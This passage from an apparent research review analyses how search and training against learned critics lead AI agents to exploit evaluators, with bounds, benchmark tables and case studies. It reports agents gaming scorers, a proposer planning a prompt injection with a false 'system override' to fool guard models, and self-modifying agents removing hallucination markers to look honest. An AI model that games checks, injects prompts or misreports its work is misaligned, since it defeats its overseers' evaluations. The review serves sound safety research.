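| GSM8K | 79.3% → 71.5% | 82.6% → 81.1% | 81.3% → 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% → 8.5% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 13.6% → 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3% → 1.7% | 18.5% → 11.0% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the critic's score and picking the most typical answer worked best. In one example from GSM8K, the critic ranked a long, wrong answer first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it down to 996th. The paper, which shares an author (Block) with Huang and colleagues' paper, criticizes their method as too conservative because it avoids all unusual answers, including good ones.

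These remedies either keep the search near what the proposer usually writes or stop the search early. They all rely on the proposer's usual output being fairly safe.

### When the bound says little

A narrow search protects against very little if the base policy already favors exploits. Suppose training has taught a proposer to special-case the tests in one patch out of 10. A set of 16 patches then has an 81% chance of containing at least one such patch, so the outcome depends almost entirely on whether the critic catches it. The penalty for unusual answers doesn't help, because exploits are typical for this proposer. A good critic would still help a great deal, since the scaffold has to submit an exploit only when all 16 patches are exploits.

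Evolutionary search weakens the bound in another way, because earlier winners go into the proposer's prompt and change p. Over several rounds, the bound is N times the sum of p₁, p₂, p₃ and so on, where each term is the rate of exploits given that round's prompts. Suppose p starts at one in a million and rises tenfold per round as the winners get closer to an exploit. The chance that a round of 16 proposals contains an exploit then rises from 0.0016% in the first round to about 15% in the fifth, which measuring p on the original prompt would not detect.

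Retraining the proposer on the outputs that won has a similar effect, and it lasts beyond the task. Suppose the critic always ranks an exploit first and the new proposer exactly reproduces the distribution of best-of-16 outputs. Each round then multiplies p, the chance that a single proposal is an exploit, by almost 16 while p is small. Starting from one in a million, p would be about 0.03% after two rounds, 6% after four and 65% after five. The agent would then usually produce an exploit on its first attempt, without any search.

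## What happens when search against a learned critic gets wider and deeper

Mathematics problems are useful for measuring how more search affects an agent's results, because a program can check the final answer without relying on the critic. The proposer also only writes text and has nothing to tamper with, so a wrong answer with a high score must come from the critic scoring that text incorrectly.

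### An early lead that becomes a deficit

Yu and colleagues ran step-level beam search on GSM8K and MATH, a harder benchmark of competition problems, with Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B as proposers. The critic was either a value model or a process reward model. They compared the search with repeated sampling, in which the proposer writes complete solutions independently and no critic intervenes. They measured *coverage*, the share of problems for which at least one finished solution is right.

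When each method produced a single solution, beam search was well ahead, by more than 20 percentage points with a process reward model on GSM8K. That lead was gone by 16 solutions, and at 32 the search was about 5 points behind. On MATH, search with a value model fell behind at only four solutions and trailed by about 20 points at 32.

Beam search and repeated sampling produced the same number of finished solutions, but beam search generated eight candidates per kept path at every step. It therefore generated roughly eight times as many steps as repeated sampling, and still solved fewer problems.

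The table shows how far beam search with DeepSeekMath is ahead or behind, in percentage points of coverage. For each of the last two rows, Yu and colleagues left problems of that row's level out of the training data.

| MATH problems | Value model, 1 solution | Value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 (easiest) | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
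| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 (hardest) | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 4, unfamiliar | +14.1 | −25.8 | +8.1 | −46.1 |
| Level 5, unfamiliar | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The deficits are mostly larger on harder problems, and even larger on unfamiliar ones. This is a drawback for step-level search, which developers use mainly for problems where good solutions are rare.

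To find the cause, Yu and colleagues examined searches in which a value model kept eight paths from 64 candidates at each step. They had the proposer finish each partial solution several times (four on GSM8K, 16 elsewhere) and called it valid if any attempt reached the right answer. In 77% to 89% of the failed searches, depending on the model and benchmark, the proposer had generated valid paths at some step and the critic's ranking discarded them all. In the rest, the proposer hadn't generated a valid path. This test is demanding for a critic because a path that succeeds once in 16 attempts counts as valid but may look much like one that never succeeds.

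The proposers and critics were also small by today's standards, and Yu and colleagues did not test whether larger critics would do better. They suspect that the process reward models did poorly partly because their training labels were noisy.

### Coverage and the accuracy of a single answer

Coverage is the right measure when something reliable, such as a proof checker, can pick the correct solution out of the set. A scaffold that has only a critic must submit one solution without a reliable way to identify the correct one, so coverage can be misleading.

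Suppose independent samples are each right 20% of the time. With 32 of them, coverage is 99.9%. Now suppose beam search ends with 32 solutions that share most of their steps, so all are right on 60% of problems and all are wrong on the rest. Its coverage is only 60%, but one of its solutions picked at random is right three times as often as an independent sample. The deficits at 32 solutions therefore don't show that an agent that submits one answer should avoid step-level search.

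*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) compared best-of-8 sampling with tree search on 23 mathematics benchmarks, using one 7-billion-parameter proposer and its matching process reward model. Best-of-8, which submitted the sample whose last step scored highest, averaged 72.7% accuracy. The better of two versions of beam search averaged 71.9%, and Monte Carlo tree search averaged 71.2%. Neither search differed from best-of-8 by a statistically significant amount, but both generated many more tokens. At least one of the eight samples was right on 79.8% of problems, so best-of-8 lost about seven points by ranking a wrong answer above a right one.

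By this measure, deeper search wasted computation more than it caused collapse. The exception was greedy best-first search, which averaged 46.0% and always continues from the highest-scoring partial solution anywhere in the tree.

The critic's scores were less informative earlier in a solution, where step-level search depends on them most. The correlation between the score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution, but about 0.37 ten steps earlier. The correlation was generally weaker on problems unlike those in the critic's training data. Best-of-8 uses only the scores of finished solutions. So did the version of Monte Carlo tree search that Cinquin and colleagues tested, which may be why its performance held up.

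### How errors accumulate over many steps

In *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, Joo and Klabjan (2026) analyze how one bad selection can ruin a search. They call a partial solution *viable* if some continuation of it reaches the right answer. In the simplest case, the search keeps only the top-scoring candidate at each step, so it fails as soon as that candidate is not viable.

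The critic's score in their model is the true value of the partial solution, plus a bounded bias, plus random noise. The noise follows a normal (Gaussian) distribution and is independent for every candidate. Take a step with v viable and n non-viable candidates. Let g be the largest advantage of any viable candidate over any non-viable one, after bias, measured in standard deviations of the noise. Theorem 1 then gives, for any number a,

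P(the search keeps a non-viable candidate) ≥ Φ(a)^v × [1 − Φ(a + g)^n],

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The proof sets a cutoff score. The first factor is a lower bound on the chance that noise leaves every viable candidate below the cutoff, and the second is a lower bound on the chance that noise raises at least one non-viable candidate above the cutoff. When both happen, a non-viable candidate has the top score. Since the inequality holds for every a, we can choose the a that gives the strongest bound.

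Suppose 2 of 16 candidates are viable and the gap is two noise units. Setting a ≈ −0.15 gives the largest lower bound on the probability of failure. The first factor is then 0.44² ≈ 0.19 and the second is 1 − 0.968¹⁴ ≈ 0.37, so the search fails at this step with a probability of at least 7.1%.

Corollary 3 extends this to a whole solution. If δ_t is the lower bound on failure at step t, then

P(still viable after T steps) ≤ E[(1 − δ₁)(1 − δ₂) … (1 − δ_T)],

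where E is the average over possible search histories. If 20 steps are all like the example, the search stays viable with a probability of at most 0.929²⁰ ≈ 0.23, so it fails at least 77% of the time. Keeping several paths helps, because the search then fails only if non-viable candidates take every place. With four kept paths and the same mix of candidates, the bound falls to about 0.5% per step, or 9% over 20 steps.

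These figures are minimums. If every viable candidate is exactly two noise units better than every non-viable one, a search that keeps one path fails about 19% of the time at each step, while picking one of the 16 candidates at random would fail 87.5% of the time. The theorem therefore shows that search with a critic that is right on most steps can still lose most long solutions, but not that searching with this critic is worse than not searching.

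The calculation also treats a bad selection as final, but a language model can sometimes correct a mistake by starting again and reach the right answer. Under the definition, such a path was viable throughout. Proposers that often correct themselves should therefore lose fewer solutions than their number of wrong steps would suggest.

### When more candidates help

Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, use a similar model to estimate the largest useful pool of candidates. If exactly one candidate is correct, the limit is

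1 + exp(Δ² / 2σ²),

where Δ is the difference in true quality between the correct candidate and the others, and σ is the standard deviation of the critic's noise. The limit is about 8 candidates at a gap of two noise units and 91 at a gap of three, so a moderately better critic can support a much wider search.

One study tested beam search with three proposer models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on 5,975 questions. With four paths kept and 16 candidates per step, scoring with a process reward model raised accuracy by 3.4 to 8.9 points over a single sample. Scoring by how probable the text was under the proposer itself left accuracy level for one model and lowered it by 3.9 and 5.4 points for the other two. The study's budget didn't allow more than four paths, so the experiment didn't find the width at which the process reward model would stop helping.

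The limit depends heavily on the assumption that only one candidate is correct however large the pool is. If the proposer's habits stay the same, a larger pool normally contains more correct candidates too. The table uses the earlier gap of two noise units and a search that keeps one path:

| Viable candidates | Non-viable candidates | Chance that the top score is non-viable |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 | 19% |
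| 2 | 62 | 40% |
| 8 | 56 | 7% |

Under independent Gaussian noise, adding only bad candidates doubles the failure rate, whereas adding good and bad ones in the original proportion cuts it by more than half. Such noise therefore doesn't explain why a critic would get worse as the same proposer generates more candidates. Yet when Yu and colleagues enlarged the first-step pool to 256 candidates, the critic's success in keeping a valid path barely rose and sometimes fell, even though more problems had one in the pool.

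A more likely explanation is that many candidates share the same errors. If a critic overrates one kind of mistake, a large pool may contain enough candidates with that mistake to fill the beam.

### Keeping paths that differ from each other

An experiment by Yu and colleagues fits this explanation. Instead of keeping the eight highest-scoring candidates, they drew eight at random, with probabilities based on the scores. At the highest setting they tried, a candidate scoring 1 was only about 11% more likely to be drawn than one scoring 0. On the unfamiliar Level 5 problems, this nearly random selection raised the share of steps that kept a valid path by 11.2 points. Eight randomly drawn candidates probably differ more from one another than the eight highest-scoring ones, so one mistake is less likely to affect them all. The experiment measured individual selection steps, not final answers.

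Joo and Klabjan propose a more systematic remedy, *maximin search*. It chooses the set of paths with the highest value of

sum of scores − B × √(sum of similarities over all ordered pairs, including each path with itself).

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and comes from the critic's internal representation of each path. B reflects how large the critic's errors might be. If similar paths get similar errors, the penalty equals the largest total error the chosen set could have.

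Suppose the search can keep two paths and B is 0.2. If the paths score 0.90 and 0.88 and have a similarity of 0.9, the pair gets 1.78 − 0.2 × √3.8 ≈ 1.39. Replacing the second path with an unrelated one that scores only 0.80 raises the result to 1.70 − 0.2 × √2 ≈ 1.42, so the search keeps the more varied pair.

Joo and Klabjan tested this with two small proposers on four benchmarks, using budgets of 16 and 64 paths. Maximin search was best or tied for best in 14 of 16 settings. They report an average relative gain of 17–35% over ordinary beam search with the same critic, but the accuracies they list imply smaller averages, from about 3% to 28%. Much of the gain comes from two sets of 30 competition problems, where going from 8.9% to 16.7% means solving two or three more problems. On the 500-problem MATH benchmark, the gains were between 0.6 and 4.4 points, which is still useful for a method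 that needs no training and adds less than 1% to the running time.

### Sampling and backtracking instead of maximizing

Beam search can fail even when the critic makes no errors. Suppose a solution's first step leads into one of two branches. In the safe branch, every solution is worth 1/512. In the risky branch, one in 1,024 is worth 1 and the rest are worth nothing. A critic that correctly predicts the average value of the proposer's solutions scores the safe branch twice as high. If the solutions worth 1 become recognizable only later, beam search drops the risky branch unless it keeps more than 512 paths.

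The example is adapted from *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025), which studies *sampling*. Sampling aims to return each solution with a probability proportional to its base-policy probability times its worth. In the two-branch problem, a third of the solutions sampled this way are worth 1.

Sampling one step at a time also goes wrong with an imperfect critic, because small errors add up over many steps. Suppose the task is to write a string of the letters a, b and c without using c, and the critic overrates any string ending in a by 10%. Sampling with its scores picks the letter a 52.4% of the time instead of 50%. The bias is hard to notice in a short string, but a string of 10,000 letters would have about 5,238 a's, while a fair sample would nearly always have between 4,900 and 5,100. A search that always took the top score would write only a's.

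Rohatgi and colleagues propose a remedy called VGB, an algorithm that can undo steps. At each move, it either goes back one step or forward to a continuation, with probability proportional to a weight. The weight for going back is the critic's score for the current partial solution, and the weight for each continuation is its base probability times its score. If the current score is 0.5 and two equally likely continuations score 0.2 and 0.1, the weights are 0.5 for going back and 0.15 for going forward, so VGB goes back 77% of the time. If the continuations score 0.6 and 0.4, it is equally likely to go either way. (These figures exclude the half of its moves on which it stays put, for technical reasons.) VGB therefore tends to undo a path that looked good but leads only to poor continuations.

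Rohatgi and colleagues prove that VGB prevents errors from compounding as solutions get longer. Even if the critic's scores for partial solutions are all off by a factor of two, VGB will sample as accurately as desired, provided it is given the exact values of finished solutions. Its running time grows roughly with the cube of the solution's length, whereas sampling whole solutions until a good one appears can take exponential time.

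A scaffold with a proof checker could meet the condition about finished solutions, but a scaffold whose learned critic also judges the finished patch could not. If that critic overrates a finished patch, backtracking will not correct the error. The experiments also used tasks very different from agent work: balancing brackets, writing Python test cases and writing sentences without the letter e. VGB generally matched the intended distribution better than step-by-step sampling, but it usually needed more computation.

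### Amplified errors and deliberate deception

Joo and Klabjan call the failure in their theorem "reward hacking", which usually means scoring well without doing the task. But the noise in their model doesn't depend on what a candidate contains, so no proposer could write a candidate to exploit it. In the experiments, Yu and colleagues trained their proposers on worked solutions, not on a critic's scores. The failures they traced are most plausibly ordinary mistakes that selection amplified.

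Deliberate deception would also require a proposer with a motive to fool the critic. One proposer might divide by zero in the middle of a long paragraph because it often makes that mistake and writes long paragraphs. Another might put the error there because it has learned that critics miss mistakes in long paragraphs. The two solutions could be identical, so reading the one the critic selected isn't enough to tell why the proposer divided by zero.

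An experimenter can learn more by examining the candidates before the critic ranks them. To test for deception, the experimenter can give a proposer the same task and partial solution in every condition, vary only what it has learned or been told about the critic, and count the mistakes that fool the critic. If these are ordinary mistakes, their rate should be about the same in every condition. Deception should raise the rate when the proposer knows what the critic misses. The partial solution has to stay the same because beam search already lets the critic influence the text that the proposer continues.

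Step-by-step ranking makes a long exploit much more likely only in the worst case, where the critic favors every step of it. A critic that ranked steps at random would not make the exploit any more likely. The weak correlations early in a solution suggest that real critics fall well short of the worst case, so the noise that discards good solutions will often discard the first steps of an exploit too. This protection would disappear if a critic consistently overrated those steps. Experiments with agents that run code can show how often that happens, but mathematics problems can't, because they contain no evaluator to corrupt.

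## What agents and evolutionary searches have done to their evaluators

Coding agents can change files and run commands, so they could in principle interfere with whatever scores them. Published results for agents that choose among 8 or 16 attempts show little sign of this. The documented exploits come mostly from evolutionary searches, which feed high-scoring candidates back to the proposer round after round. Most of the evaluators they exploited were ordinary code.

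### Choosing among 8 or 16 attempts

*SWE-World* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2026) trained a coding agent without running the programs it worked on. One language model predicts what each program or test would print. Another, the critic, writes a predicted test report for the finished patch, followed by a verdict of pass or fail. To choose among several patches, the scaffold collects three verdicts from the critic on each one and averages them.

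On SWE-bench Verified, the agent resolved 55.0% of the issues with a single attempt and 68.2% when the critic chose the best of eight, a gain of 66 issues out of 500. The rate rose steadily from one attempt to eight. Two critics from other projects also improved on a single attempt at the same task, but by less. With one, the rate stopped rising at about five attempts and ended at 59.4%. With the other, it fluctuated after three and ended at 59.6%.

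The winning critic's input included the human-written reference patch and the code of the tests that determine the result, neither of which it would have for a new bug. The other two critics judged the record of the run, so the comparison is uneven. The gain of 13.2 points probably overstates what a critic could add in ordinary use. Even with the extra information, about 22% of the patches the winning critic approved in a separate test were wrong.

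The checklist critic that Raghavendra and colleagues built had no access to the reference patch or the hidden tests. It chose among 16 attempts at each issue:

| Proposer | Random attempt | Critic's choice | Best available attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 22.6% | 40.6% | 51.4% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B | 39.6% | 54.2% | 65.6% |

The critic achieved 63% of the possible improvement with the first proposer and 56% with the second. Four other ways of choosing, including generated tests and a judge without a checklist, also beat random choice by at least eight points. So a narrow search with an imperfect critic helps a good deal in practice.

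The critic still missed a working patch on more than 50 issues for each proposer, but this isn't evidence that any patch exploited it, because ordinary errors are enough to explain many such misses. For the first proposer, a randomly chosen correct patch outscored a randomly chosen incorrect one 88.6% of the time. If the scores of correct and incorrect patches follow normal distributions of equal width, and only one of 16 patches is correct, a critic this accurate ranks it first only about half the time.

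The checklist scores also suggest that most of the failures did not involve cheating. Incorrect patches usually did well on the criteria covering cheating and careless changes, such as weakening the tests, and lost points for missed requirements, unnecessary edits or runtime errors. Some of the critic's apparent mistakes may have been valid objections. When a patch passed the tests but got a low checklist score, a second language model judged 54% of the objections useful, often because the patch had missed the root cause or an unusual case.

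In these experiments, the proposer tended to write patches that were honest attempts, and the search picked out better ones. *SWE-World* reports one clear case of exploitation, but it came from training. Sun, Song and colleagues trained an agent on the verdicts of a weaker critic that didn't reason before answering. After about 20 training steps, the agent's runs became drastically shorter because it had learned to submit short, invalid solutions that the critic accepted.

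### Critics on long runs

A critic that reads the whole run has more to check as the run gets longer. *Aligning Agents via Planning* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect with Plan-RewardBench, in which a critic picks the better of two runs by a tool-using agent on the same task. The runs last 2 to 64 turns, with a median of 9. About 70% of them come from agents working normally, and the rest contain planted faults. Some of these faults change only what the agent writes, not its tool calls or their results.

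A panel of language models labelled the pairs, and two people independently judged 291 of them. The two people's agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.86 for safety refusals and lowest for complex planning, at 0.71. The labels should therefore be fairly reliable, but somewhat less so for the harder tasks.

The benchmark covers reward models that output a number, reward models that write out their reasoning, and general prompted judges, and all three did sharply worse on long runs. As in the mathematics experiments, a critic that is close to guessing can do little to favor an exploit or to reject one. For example, one of the faults the benchmark includes is reporting a result that no tool returned. If a proposer often does this, a critic that misses it on long runs offers little protection.

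None of the agents in Plan-RewardBench were searching for ways to fool the critic, so the benchmark shows how much room for error there is, but not how often a search would exploit it.

### Evolutionary search against coded evaluators

AlphaEvolve, an evolutionary coding agent from Google DeepMind, searches much more widely. Its candidates are programs, its evaluator is ordinary code, and a run may involve thousands of calls to the proposer. In *Mathematical Exploration and Discovery at Scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) used it on 67 mathematics problems and matched or improved on the best known results for many of them. They also report a "cheating phenomenon", in which the search exploited flaws in the set-up instead of solving the problem.

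In the first problem attempted, the programs proposed mathematical functions, and the evaluator estimated their integrals numerically. The search always ended up with a highly irregular function that exploited the integration method and got an impossibly high score. A numerical integrator typically samples a function at a limited number of points, so it can badly misjudge one that changes sharply between them. Mathematicians had already proved that the quantity couldn't exceed 0.411, so anything higher had to be an error, but few coding tasks have a known limit like this.

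A problem about graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, shows in more detail how such an exploit works. The more edges a large graph has, the more triangles it must contain, and mathematicians know the minimum for every edge density. Georgiev and colleagues tested whether AlphaEvolve could rediscover the curve of these minimums. Each program had to output 100 graphs. The evaluator plotted each graph by its edge density and triangle density, joined neighboring points with straight lines and measured the area underneath, with smaller areas scoring better.

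The flaw is that the true curve bulges upward in places, so a straight line between two points on it can pass below it. A graph with an edge density of 1/2 need not contain any triangles, while one with an edge density of 2/3 must have a triangle density of at least 2/9. Halfway between these edge densities, the straight line is at a triangle density of 0.111, but no graph can go below about 0.119. The evolved programs spaced their points to cut off as much of these bulges as possible and scored better than any real graphs could.

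The misrepresentation in this case came almost entirely from the search. The prompt was only a request for 100 lists of numbers, with no explanation of what they were for, so the proposer can hardly have planned to misrepresent the curve. The search kept building on programs whose points happened to skip the bulges because those programs scored better.

Georgiev and colleagues fixed the problem by changing the evaluator to fill the gaps between points with values that were never too low. It could do this because the minimum triangle density can rise by at most three times as much as the edge density. Leaving a gap no longer helped, and the search converged on the correct curve.

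They built similar protections into other problems:

- In a search for polygons whose corners are at certain equal distances, they divided the error by the square of the shortest side, so that bunching the corners together wouldn't pay.
- In a search for cylinders that all touch each other, every contact had to be inside a cube with sides of length 100. Otherwise nearly parallel cylinders could have exploited rounding errors.
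- For another problem, they compared a fast evaluator that rounds its numbers with a slower one that uses exact fractions.

These repairs are possible because a mathematician can precisely define a valid answer. Developers use learned critics because nobody can define a good patch that precisely.

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, ran into a similar problem with its AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system that writes fast programs for graphics chips. The newsletter Import AI (2025) reported that some of the programs, which had seemed to be 10 to 100 times faster than standard ones, were bogus. An outside user who examined them noticed that the system had found a way to use the evaluator's memory to avoid the check for correct results. A program without access to that memory couldn't use this trick, however wide the search.

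### Evolved programs that question language models

Two of AlphaEvolve's exploits involved language models. In both experiments, the evolved programs could query other models while the evaluator tested the programs. Each test required many calls, so Georgiev and colleagues used very cheap models.

In the first experiment, a program had to identify a hidden mathematical function. It earned 1,000 points for a correct answer, lost 1 point each time it looked up the function's value at a given input, and lost 10 each time it put a simple question to an "oracle", a language model that had been given the function and told never to reveal it. But the evolved programs phrased questions in ways that led the oracle to reveal the function anyway. For example, it began one answer by asking whether "the function 1 / (x + 6)" was periodic. After that, the best programs competed mainly on how quickly they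 could trick the oracle. Georgiev and colleagues then allowed it to answer only yes or no, which stopped it from revealing the function, although many of its answers were wrong.

The second experiment was a logic puzzle with three doors hiding $0, $100 and $110. Of the three guards, one always tells the truth, one always lies and one is truthful only about the first door. A program could ask two yes-or-no questions before opening a door. The evaluator tested each program on all 36 arrangements of guards and prizes, with cheap language models playing the guards, and scored it by the average amount it won.

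Within minutes, the search found a strategy that is logically certain to win $110. It earned only $83 on average because the models playing the guards couldn't reliably follow the complicated questions. The search then tried other wordings:

| What the program asked or told the guard | Average winnings |
|---|---|
| A logically correct but convoluted question | $83 |
| The same question in clearer words | $93–94 |
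| A request for a plain fact check | $96 |
| A request to answer as the truthful guard would | $98 |
| A false report of a system error that requires truthful answers | $103 |
| A false "system override" that suspends the guard's personality | $110 |

Each average comes from only 36 games, so differences of a few dollars could be luck, but the rise from $83 to $110 is hard to explain as luck.

This time the proposer planned the deception. In its notes, it proposed a prompt injection, which is text designed to override another model's instructions, and wrote, "we attack the framework of the simulation itself." The search helped by showing the proposer how much each wording earned. The programs' ability to send the guards any text also helped.

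The search favored cheating partly because the evaluator underrated good work. If the guards had understood the original question, the honest strategy would already have scored perfectly, and tricking them could not have raised the score. A critic that often rejects sound patches could create the same pressure to cheat in a coding agent that sees its scores and tries again.

Neither experiment directly tests a learned critic, because ordinary code computed the score in both. The oracle supplied information, and the guards took part in a game. But a prompted judge shares the guards' weakness, because it also reads text that the proposer controls. A patch could contain a comment with a false system override, and an evolutionary scaffold would build on that patch if the comment raised the patch's score.

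### A self-modifying agent and its hallucination check

The Darwin Gödel Machine comes closer to an agent that interferes with its own evaluator. It is named after the Gödel machine, which has to prove that a change to its code is an improvement before making it (Sakana AI, *The Darwin Gödel Machine*). *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round, it picks a parent, favoring agents with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes an improvement and edits its own code. The system then tests the new agent on the benchmark.

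Over 80 rounds, the score on SWE-bench Verified rose from 20.0% to 50.0%, although the underlying language model never changed. The agents could rewrite their own tools and procedures, but not the archive or the rule for picking parents.

The system was also supposed to stop its agents from making false claims about their tool use, such as claiming to have run tests when they hadn't. According to the technology site The Decoder, the system developed some real countermeasures, but in other cases it removed the markers that revealed the false claims, so the agents only appeared more honest. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened more often when the agents could see the checking functions.

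This is closest to reward-input tampering, because the check stayed the same but no longer received the evidence it needed. It was possible because the agents could edit the code that the markers depended on. The breadth of the search can't explain it, because by the Np bound, 80 new agents have less than a 0.01% chance of including a change that the proposer makes once in a million attempts. If the hallucination test was of a similar size, the language model must have been fairly likely to propose such changes once it was working on its own code and scores.

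A developer could prevent this exploit by recording tool use outside the agent's code. Hiding the checking functions is weaker protection, because an agent that can edit the evidence might still remove it by accident.

### What models do without a search

A proposer may be inclined to take shortcuts before any scaffold ranks its actions. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, looked for this tendency by turning a set of small grid-based games into text. In some of the games, the observed reward differs from a hidden reward that measures what the designers wanted. The prompt gave a model the grid and the available moves but did not explain the goal. Each model played 100 games of up to 50 moves, writing one move at a time, with no critic to rank the alternatives.

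One of the games, Tomato Watering, is a simple version of reward-input tampering. The agent should water the plants, but it can also use a bucket that makes them all look watered.

| Model | Observed reward | Hidden reward |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10.7 | 3.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 13.3 | 3.4 |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3-235B-Thinking | 7.8 | 3.8 |
| Approximate maximum | 55 | 15 |

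Three of the four models got more observed reward than their performance warranted, but none came near the maximum. An agent that was trying to exploit the bucket should have done much better, so these models probably used it only briefly. The study reports average rewards, not how often each model tampered, and a model that lacks information about the goal may go to the bucket simply to test what it does. The results show that a proposer can tamper by accident without a search, but they are weak evidence that it tampers intentionally. A scaffold that ranked whole games by observed reward would still pick those in which the agent spent the most time at the bucket.

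In Boat Race, the agent should complete laps of a track but can also collect reward by stepping back and forth over one arrow. Çağatan and Zhao describe a game in which GPT-5-mini got stuck in this loop, although it mentioned in its reasoning that it had been going back and forth. Qwen3-235B-Thinking completed laps without being told to. Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged a hidden reward of −9 without instructions and 22 when the prompt explained the goal, compared with 48 for the Thinking model. Explaining the goal closed more than half the gap between the two models, so unclear instructions seem to matter a lot, although Çağatan and Zhao conclude that they aren't the main problem.

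Çağatan and Zhao also trained smaller models, with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, on the observed reward. Before training, they did badly at everything and showed no comparable gap between the two rewards. After training on Boat Race, the models with 7 and 14 billion parameters had an observed reward of about 22 and a hidden reward near 0, because they settled into the back-and-forth loop. Encouraging exploration didn't solve the problem in a similar game. The training algorithm compared a few sampled games at a time and reinforced the better ones. The models found the loop immediately and never completed a lap, so the algorithm had no good example to reinforce.

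## How the proposing model can come to aim at the critic

The small models that Çağatan and Zhao trained on Boat Race fell into a loop that happened to earn high reward. They may have learned only a habit, and a proposer that has only habits does not aim at the critic. It can come to do so in three ways: it may see the critic's judgments and revise its work, developers may train it on those judgments, or earlier training may have taught it to work out what graders reward. The Np bound is reassuring only when p, the chance that one sample is an exploit, stays small.

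### Revising in response to scores

In plain best-of-N, the proposer gets no feedback. In a refinement loop, the critic's output goes back into the prompt:

```
refine(task, rounds):
    draft = sample from proposer(task)
    for each round:
        feedback = critic(task, draft)
        draft    = sample from proposer(task, draft, feedback)
    return draft
```

Suppose the critic's score depends partly on 20 superficial choices, such as whether the comments sound confident, and each choice has two settings, one of which scores higher. A proposer that chooses at random picks all 20 higher-scoring settings in about one in a million patches (1 in 2²⁰). Best-of-21 sampling therefore has at most a 0.002% chance of submitting such a patch. But a proposer that sees its scores can change one choice at a time and keep the changes that help. If each choice adds separately to the score and the critic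 is consistent, 21 scores are enough to find all 20 higher-scoring settings. This can happen when the proposer is just following an instruction to raise its score, even if it isn't trying to fool the critic.

Two studies from 2024 found this kind of drift. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Jane Pan and colleagues had a language model revise essays using ratings from a second copy of the model. The ratings kept rising after human judges stopped seeing improvement. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking*, Alexander Pan and colleagues had an agent rewrite its tweets to get more engagement, and the tweets became more engaging but also more toxic. Neither study changed the model's weights, so the drift came entirely from the feedback in the prompt.

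A newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, has gone further and used its submissions to investigate the evaluator. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) describes a test by the evaluation group METR in which the model put exploits into its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden test suite. The evaluator was a set of tests, not a learned critic, but any scaffold that returns results between attempts offers a similar opportunity. AlphaEvolve's false "system override" also emerged from repeated scoring.

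The risk depends on what the feedback contains. A counterexample like those Sun and colleagues' verifier can return mostly gives the proposer information about its code, while a grade also gives it information about the grader. One precaution is to revise using one critic's comments and choose the final version using a second critic whose output the proposer never sees. This works only to the extent that the two critics make different mistakes.

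### Training on the critic's choices

Developers often want to keep what a search has found, and the simplest way is to train the proposer on the winning candidates. This teaches the proposer the critic's ordinary biases as well as rare exploits. Suppose 20% of patches contain confident comments, which don't improve quality but raise the critic's score by one standard deviation. If the scores are otherwise normally distributed, about 56% of best-of-16 winners have such comments. A proposer that learns to reproduce the winners exactly will include such comments about 56% of the time, and about 89% of the time after a second round.

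Reinforcement learning makes smaller adjustments but many more of them. It is also widespread. Of 39 representative models for repairing software released between February 2025 and May 2026, 24 used it, according to the survey by Jiang and colleagues. Many use test results as the reward, but a critic's score can be used instead.

GRPO, a common training algorithm, has the proposer make several attempts at the same task. It computes each attempt's *advantage*, which is the attempt's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training then makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely. If seven attempts score 0.60 and an exploit scores 0.95, the exploit's advantage is √7, or about 2.6. The advantage would be the same if the exploit scored only 0.61, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the size of the lead. When the other attempts tie,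 training therefore reinforces an exploit that the critic slightly overrates as strongly as one that it badly overrates.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) predicts how behaviors spread during this training with a replicator equation, an idea from population genetics:

change in a behavior's share per batch = k × its current share × its average advantage.

The constant k depends on the training set-up, and Beam's developers estimated it from a single run. If k times the advantage is 0.1, a rare exploit becomes ten times as common every 23 batches. The developers found that a behavior's starting frequency and advantage together predicted its growth better than starting frequency alone. They used such predictions to design filters and reward changes that suppressed unwanted habits, such as unnecessary formatting.

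A behavior can also spread without the critic rewarding it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this with a toy policy whose reward depended only on the quality of its actions. A trait that tended to accompany good actions became more common, and one that tended to accompany poor actions became rarer. So if confident comments multiply during training, it may just be because they are more common in good patches, not because the critic overrates them or the proposer is trying to please it.

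In the same experiments, training could not strengthen a trait that none of the policy's actions displayed. A run with 512 attempts per step and 300 steps makes about 154,000 attempts. An exploit with a probability of one in a million has about a 14% chance of appearing at least once, unless its probability rises for some other reason. One with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear about 15 times, which gives training something to reinforce. Training therefore searches much more widely than best-of-16, though it spreads its attempts over many tasks.

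### When one critic both trains and ranks

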